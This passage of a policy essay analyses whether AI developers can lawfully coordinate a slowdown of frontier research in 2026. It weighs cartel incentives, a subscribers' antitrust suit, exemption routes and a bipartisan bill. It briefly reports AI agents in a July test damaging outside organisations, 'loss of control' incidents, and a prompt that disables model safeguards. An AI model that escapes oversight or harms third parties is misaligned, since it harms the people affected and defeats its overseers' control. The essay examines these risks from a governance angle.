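Penalties are harder to design for a slowdown than for an ordinary cartel, because cheating can win a lead that may last. Suppose the members keep to the old rate of progress while one secretly moves at 1.9 times that rate. After one month the cheater is 0.9 months ahead, and after six months it is 5.4 months ahead. A fine would leave it with that lead. If it had to wait until the others caught up, it would keep only the profit it earned in the meantime. In the repeated game, a pact that is impossible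 when cheating brings a permanent lead becomes possible again if that lead is taken away. Only a government could reliably enforce such a wait, and it would have to discover the breach before the lead became too large to reverse.

Members would also need a rule for resuming, so that nobody keeps waiting for weeks after a rival has restarted, as could have happened in October. A workable rule might require evaluators to confirm that the safeguards were ready, and every member to learn of the confirmation on the same day.

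### Whether customers already punish unsafe AI

Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. If customers punish unsafe products, each company has its own reason to wait until a model is safe, and a pact adds little. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any agreement, which fits this view.

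Customers have much less influence over what a company does before it has anything to sell. About 95% of the agents in the July test ran on an internal research model, which no customer had bought, and the damage was to other organisations. Customers also can't tell whether a developer's staff still direct its research. They may prefer the developer that has handed the most control of its research to AI, if its models improve faster.

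Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability but doesn't think it is enough. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company can't compensate everyone after a large enough catastrophe.

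### A leader that asks its rivals to slow down

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its position. Il Foglio calls the plan a case of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic would gain an advantage if the state imposed on everyone a burden it already bears. The American Conservative adds that heavy rules would hurt small newcomers most, because only large companies can easily afford to comply. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale days before the June essay.

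The timing has more than one possible explanation. A warning that AI may soon build itself is also advertising for the company that makes the AI. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace embarrassed the company while it was calling for restraint, but it may have pleased investors. Anthropic then delayed its next model. It did so 11 days after listing its shares, when it already had the investors' money.

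Motives matter less if the design of the limit prevents abuse. Suppose a leader scores 100 on some capability scale and gains 2 points a month, while a follower scores 90 and gains 3. The follower catches up in ten months. If a pact holds both to 1 point a month, the follower never catches up, which is what the critics fear. If the pact instead stops anyone from passing 100 until evaluators approve the safeguards, the leader must stop immediately and the follower can catch up in less than four months.

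Amodei hopes pacing will not make developers give up "commercial advantage", so he seems to mean something more like the equal speed limit. A limit on AI-led research would be fairer to followers, because it would mostly restrict the companies that have automated the most. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would also spare most newcomers, including developers of open models that stay well behind the frontier.

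### Companies and countries outside the pact

Amodei accepts that some American companies won't join a slowdown voluntarily, and argues that regulation is the most effective method because it would cover them too. Regulation would need the administration's agreement, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted for voluntary coordination has also met resistance in Washington. For now, companies that want to slow down together must worry about both antitrust law and competitors that keep going.

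American law can't bind Chinese developers. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep export controls against China while negotiating with it. In his view, the controls make a slowdown feasible because they help preserve the American lead.

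How much of that lead the Americans would lose by slowing down depends on how fast each side is improving. Suppose American models were improving at twice the old rate and Chinese models at 1.5 times it. If the Americans slowed to 1.5, their lead would stay the same. If they slowed to the old rate, they would lose half a month of their lead every month. Amodei makes the same argument when he says that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little.

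He thinks the most feasible agreement with China would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. The two governments have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents and on further talks, but these don't give either side a way to check the other's training runs.

### Whether safety attracts talent and customers

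Amodei's answer to a race to the bottom is a "Race to the Top", in which recruits, customers and the media reward a careful company until its rivals copy it. The embedded evaluators are the best recent test of this idea. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman promised to match them, and within about two months OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. Anthropic's example probably helped, although the Hugging Face attack and the Accord were also pushing OpenAI in that direction. OpenAI adopted evaluators more readily than it gave them the broad access that makes them useful.

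Mowshowitz suggests that job candidates may praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in there, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. That mistake could still lead rivals to improve their own safeguards.

Customers can reward a company for letting evaluators in without giving up anything themselves. If a company slowed down alone, customers who stayed would have to accept a weaker model than a faster rival offered, and the company might lose more customers than its reputation for safety had won. It might also lose its lead over rivals, and Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company with a lead.

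## Whether antitrust law lets AI companies slow down together

When Amodei called for a joint slowdown in September 2026, he asked the US government to waive antitrust law for some of the necessary talks. Six days later, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI), claiming that the four had already made an illegal agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so the legality of a slowdown depends first on what the companies promise one another.

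### Four ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
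4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A developer that stops work on its own failed model is acting alone, which Section 1 allows. The risk arises when its rivals stop too, because they may have agreed to. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which differ in who promises what. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the antitrust risk of each.

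| Version | What a developer promises | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press it to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | In a contract with rivals, to have its models tested, report failures and pause | High, and a court might apply the per se rule |
| Shared auditor | In its own contract with the auditor, to pause when any developer's model fails | Considerable, but easier to defend |
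| Legal requirement | Nothing, because the law orders the pause | None, if it only obeys the law |

An agreement among AI companies to pause development is legally risky because it limits output. Judges ordinarily condemn such limits under the per se rule, as they do price fixing, without considering the justification. They have made exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered the justification for limits on televised college football because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules. AI companies can sell models without pausing together, so that comparison doesn't help them much. They would do better to argue that judges have never seen an agreement like theirs, since courts are slower to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements.

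The shared auditor looks safer because no developer signs anything with a rival, but a court could still treat the separate contracts as one agreement, since each developer would stop work when another's model failed. In the 1990s, for example, the retailer Toys "R" Us made separate deals with toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, and each maker went along on the understanding that its rivals would too. A federal appeals court accepted in 2000 that the makers had in effect agreed with one another. An independent auditor that applies objective tests has a much better motive than a retailer trying to weaken its competitors, and Felstead thinks this could help the developers argue for the rule of reason.

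In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and to help it. Carrying out that promise would also turn it into an agreement between competitors. OpenAI can stop competing by itself, but it can't easily help a rival that hasn't consented, and the Charter envisages "case-by-case agreements". Felstead concludes that such an agreement might count as an illegal limit on output. The companies could defend OpenAI's withdrawal as an ancillary restraint, but they would have to show that their joint project needed it.

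### Commitments that are also evidence

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features a pause needs in order to hold would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. These features are firm commitments, notice of failed tests, a way to verify that every developer has stopped, and consequences for any that hasn't.

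Prompt notice and penalties both make a pact easier to sustain when companies deal with one another repeatedly. But in an antitrust case, the notices would be a record of what rivals told one another, and the penalties would suggest that the companies intended the pact to be binding. The companies could make their promises vaguer and drop the penalties, but they would then have less reason to trust one another.

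Penalties for breaking an agreement to pause training might not work. US courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that antitrust law forbids, so if one developer resumed training early, the others probably couldn't sue it for breach. They would have to rely on retaliation, and if they jointly refused to deal with that developer, they could face a second antitrust claim.

However, companies can have their conduct verified without promising each other anything. Anthropic decided on its own to wait 14 days before using a new model in research. Suppose OpenAI adopted the same wait, METR checked both companies and published its findings, and each company remained free to change its policy. Each would then know what the other was doing. Matching a rival in this way does not by itself break Section 1. A contract between the two companies to wait 14 days would carry much greater legal risk,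 even though their conduct would be the same.

This arrangement could be enough where a firm wants to be careful as long as its rival is. That is the case in the version of the game where customers punish a firm that drops review while its rival keeps it. The arrangement is much less likely to work where a cheater can gain a lasting lead, because the companies then need penalties that take the lead away, and they can't safely arrange those among themselves.

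The wording of a pact matters too. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is easier to defend, but only if the companies actually set their own timetables.

Under a similar test in the European letter to the carmakers, each company must remain free to do better than its rivals. A cap on how much a model may improve each month fails that test, because a company with excellent safeguards would have to stop at the same point as a careless one. There is more room for competition under a rule that a model able to break into computers must pass certain safety tests before it is developed further, because companies can try to pass sooner than their rivals. That rule still limits a company's output until it passes, so it is legally risky, though less so than the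 cap.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the suit on 18 September in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay. They say slower development harms them by making their subscriptions worth less.

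The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but think a joint slowdown lets companies avoid individual responsibility. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warns that AI could escape human control and "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies govern its safety.

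None of the four companies had responded when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. The reported arguments since then have been about procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October. Companies often use arbitration to prevent customers from suing as a group. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the others. The court had apparently not yet ruled on whether the complaint describes an antitrust violation.

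The plaintiffs will have trouble showing that they lost anything. They sued six days after the alleged agreement, which left little time for their subscriptions to get worse. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up by October also weakens their case. An agreement could still have slowed Anthropic down, but the plaintiffs would have to show how much faster it would have moved without one.

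Damages could be large, because a successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times the loss. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a joint slowdown makes the services worth 5% less for a year. Each subscriber loses $12, for a total of $120 million, which triples to $360 million in damages. Each defendant can be liable for the whole sum. Companies worth over a trillion dollars could pay that, but Felstead expects their lawyers to worry about years of litigation, further class actions and claims by state attorneys general, even if the companies would eventually win.

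### Whether public support is an agreement

In a 12 September post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". That is agreement in the ordinary sense, but people can share an opinion without promising to act on it. Altman also promised in the post to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit what OpenAI can build, and Musk promised nothing.

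Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Alleging only that competitors behaved alike isn't enough, because they may have acted independently for the same reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in August, before Amodei's essay, and both had security incidents that could explain the pauses.

An older case helps the plaintiffs more. In 1934, a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely did so. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that they could be found to have conspired without having spoken to one another, because it was enough that each knew they were all being asked to act together and took part.

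Amodei's essay was certainly an invitation, but the plaintiffs seem to lack clear evidence that the others took part by slowing down. It is also hard to say what the others would have been accepting, because Amodei set out several possible kinds of limit but no particular rate of progress.

Later events could strengthen the plaintiffs' case. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Each gave its own reasons, but a plaintiff could present both decisions as parts of a common plan. Companies that want to pause alone would be wise to record their reasons before they announce anything and avoid saying that they expect rivals to follow.

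The FTC can treat a proposal to collude as an unfair method of competition even if the rival ignores it. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how to end a price war. Private plaintiffs can't bring that kind of claim. Amodei's open request for government involvement also makes his essay very different from an offer to raise prices.

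The companies are freer to lobby together. The Supreme Court has long protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The subscribers say they don't object to companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption. The employees' July letter asked for government support, so it is probably weak evidence of a private pact.

In November the companies were sued for the opposite reason. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that a coalition including Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing certain advanced models. The coalition also wants to prohibit work on AI that improves itself without human oversight. If a judge ordered all five to stop, they would be following a court order rather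 than an agreement with one another. A settlement in which they jointly agreed to stop would give them less protection from antitrust claims.

### Who wants an exemption

Amodei suggested that the government could mediate between companies or issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, because Altman's full statement in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* is about giving the public confidence in the safety of frontier AI. OpenAI can do much of that alone, whereas Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to progress.

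The officials who enforce antitrust law, and two who used to, mostly see no need for an exemption. Mondaq collects their views:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies might use it to keep out new competitors.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks current law leaves room for cooperation on safety. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.
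- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exception for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division before Woodward, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work together on security.

Ferguson's worry is reasonable, because large developers could choose safety rules that smaller ones can't afford. Woodward's and Kanter's assurances are convincing for companies that share details of an attack or test each other's models. But they don't settle the question Amodei raised. Companies most need to know whether a court would accept an agreement to build less capable models for a year, and neither Woodward nor Kanter says that it would.

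The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of antitrust experts consulted in November, without naming them or saying how many there were. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. One wanted regulation before models are released, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives did not make them safe. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

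One of the Chamber's experts criticised the idea that existing law allows safety to be weighed against lost competition. The expert thought the engineers' case arguably rules this out, and feared that officials who tried it would soon have to consider every other social goal too. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because an agency can correct its guidance more easily than Congress can correct a statute. That is an advantage when the technology changes quickly, but guidance can't change what the Supreme Court decided. If the engineers' case does rule out a safety defence, companies that agree to slow down need a new law.

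### What each legal route would protect

Companies could seek protection in several ways, and the routes that are easiest to obtain protect a joint slowdown least.

| Route | What it could protect | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | One proposed arrangement, from a federal challenge | Suits by customers and states |
| Cybersecurity statement of 2014 | Sharing technical details of attacks and defences | Agreements on pace or release dates |
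| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Pauses in members' own work |
| Standard-setting | Common tests and minimum safeguards | Rules that shut out rivals or limit output |
| New collaboration guidelines | The kinds of safety work they describe, from a federal challenge | Suits by customers and states |
| Exemption in a 2026 bill | Joint delays to address listed risks | Delays with other motives, and foreign law |
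| Binding safety law | Any pause the law orders | Promises that go beyond the law |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it has no present intention to sue, reply that it would object, or decline to answer. A favourable letter would carry some weight with a judge but wouldn't bind one, and the department could later change its mind. The process often takes months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. That is too slow for researchers who find a dangerous flaw in a rival's model, but it might suit a pause that companies plan well in advance. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the department could encourage developers to apply.

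In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Their statement covers technical material such as attack signatures, but not prices, output or strategic plans. A similar statement on AI could let OpenAI warn Anthropic that a certain prompt disables a model's safeguards, but it would not let OpenAI ask Anthropic to hold back its next model until both had fixed the problem.

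The National Cooperative Research and Production Act goes further because it is an act of Congress and binds courts. It requires judges to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, rather than three times that amount. Two developers could use the Act to build a testing laboratory under a contract. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide products, and most agreements that restrict their other research. Felstead proposes amending it to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and go through a transparent process that outsiders can review.

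Companies can also work through a standard-setting body. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how they can abuse one. A private association published an electrical safety code that many American states and cities adopted as law. A maker of plastic pipe for electrical wiring asked the association to approve its product in the code. Steel pipe makers, who would have lost business to plastic, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. The steel makers' leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

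The steel makers said plastic pipe was a fire hazard, and claimed the protection that competitors have when they lobby a government. The Supreme Court refused them that protection because they had used their votes inside a private association to keep a competing product off the market. The Court also recognised that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the process prevents companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

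A federal law gives some antitrust protection to standards organisations that are open and balance different interests, but not to the companies that take part in them. The Frontier Model Forum would have trouble qualifying by itself, because it belongs to large developers. It could reduce its risk by giving votes to smaller developers, customers and independent researchers. Even then, a standard for how auditors test monitoring would carry much less antitrust risk than one that sets when every developer must stop training.

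The Justice Department and the FTC could also replace the general guidelines on competitor collaborations that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them. The old guidelines offered a "safety zone" to collaborators with no more than 20% of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent rivals. The safety zone would have done little to protect a pact among most of the frontier developers, and it never covered agreements that were illegal per se. The agencies could promise in new guidelines to judge safety pauses under the rule of reason, but as Mondaq points out, an agency can't create a statutory exemption by interpreting the law.

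The agencies have asked the public about new guidelines, and several research institutes have urged them to cover AI safety. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance, but it had apparently published none by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were still asking for it.

### The bill that would allow joint delays

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, is the only one of these proposals written to protect joint delays. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, serious loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. To address one of these risks, companies could jointly delay developing or releasing a model, as long as they told the Justice Department first.

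The bill puts the burden of proof on the companies, which would have to show that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. This guards against a cartel that uses safety as an excuse, but an honest company could also find it hard to prove. Amodei wants pacing to preserve commercial advantages and the American lead over China as well as to reduce danger. A plaintiff would look for emails in which executives welcomed a pause because it gave them time to catch up, and would probably find some. Most companies have mixed motives, so a court might have to decide whether one such email defeats the defence.

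The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse. This safeguard is useful because a joint delay by careful companies might let a careless one take the lead. The bill would remove one penalty for cooperating, but it would not require companies to join a pause or penalize them for abandoning it.

A Just Security article supports the bill, and was written by people who had earlier drafted a similar proposal and advised the sponsors. The article notes that after the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, Congress took another 20 months to pass an exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. According to METR, the length of software tasks that AI can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate it would double five times in 20 months, a 32-fold increase.

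A law that ordered developers to stop at a certain level of danger would protect them better than any antitrust exemption, and the government could enforce it against companies that tried to cheat. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Companies that privately agreed to stop earlier than the law required would again risk antitrust liability.

A US antitrust exemption might not be enough for companies that do business in Europe, because it wouldn't bind the European Commission. The Commission could treat a private slowdown as a limit on technical development, as it did with the carmakers, and fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. European law does allow restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition.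 Developers could argue that safer AI is progress, but they would carry the burden of proof.

### Whether the law or unwillingness is stopping them

The best evidence that antitrust fears have prevented useful cooperation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model. US companies have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so companies could detect more distillation by comparing records. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

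This evidence is persuasive because distillation costs all of the companies money, so unwillingness is an unlikely explanation if they stay silent about it. Their lawyers may be too cautious, since Kanter and other experts think the law already allows genuine security work. But that caution still helps keep the companies silent, and written guidance would reduce it with little effort.

AI companies have gone ahead with other joint work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed an agreement to share information about risks, and the forum has a fund for independent safety research. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public, possibly because they feared that access to unreleased ones would attract regulators. They may equally have wanted to keep their next products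 secret from a competitor. Nothing published about the exercise shows which reason mattered more.

Antitrust law can't explain why companies have not done things they could do alone. OpenAI could give its evaluators the broad access that Altman promised without asking any rival. Every developer could publish its safety incidents promptly or adopt a 14-day wait like Anthropic's. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks, calling for all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, but none did. Felstead attributes this to the laboratories' lack of confidence that others would follow.

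Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, but the companies have hardly reached the point where it would stop them. They have not publicly agreed on what to limit, by how much or for how long. Zuckerberg doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down, and an antitrust exemption would give him no reason to change his mind. Companies that want a pact could write down its terms and ask the Justice Department for a review letter. If the department refused, Congress would at least know which promises need a change in the law.
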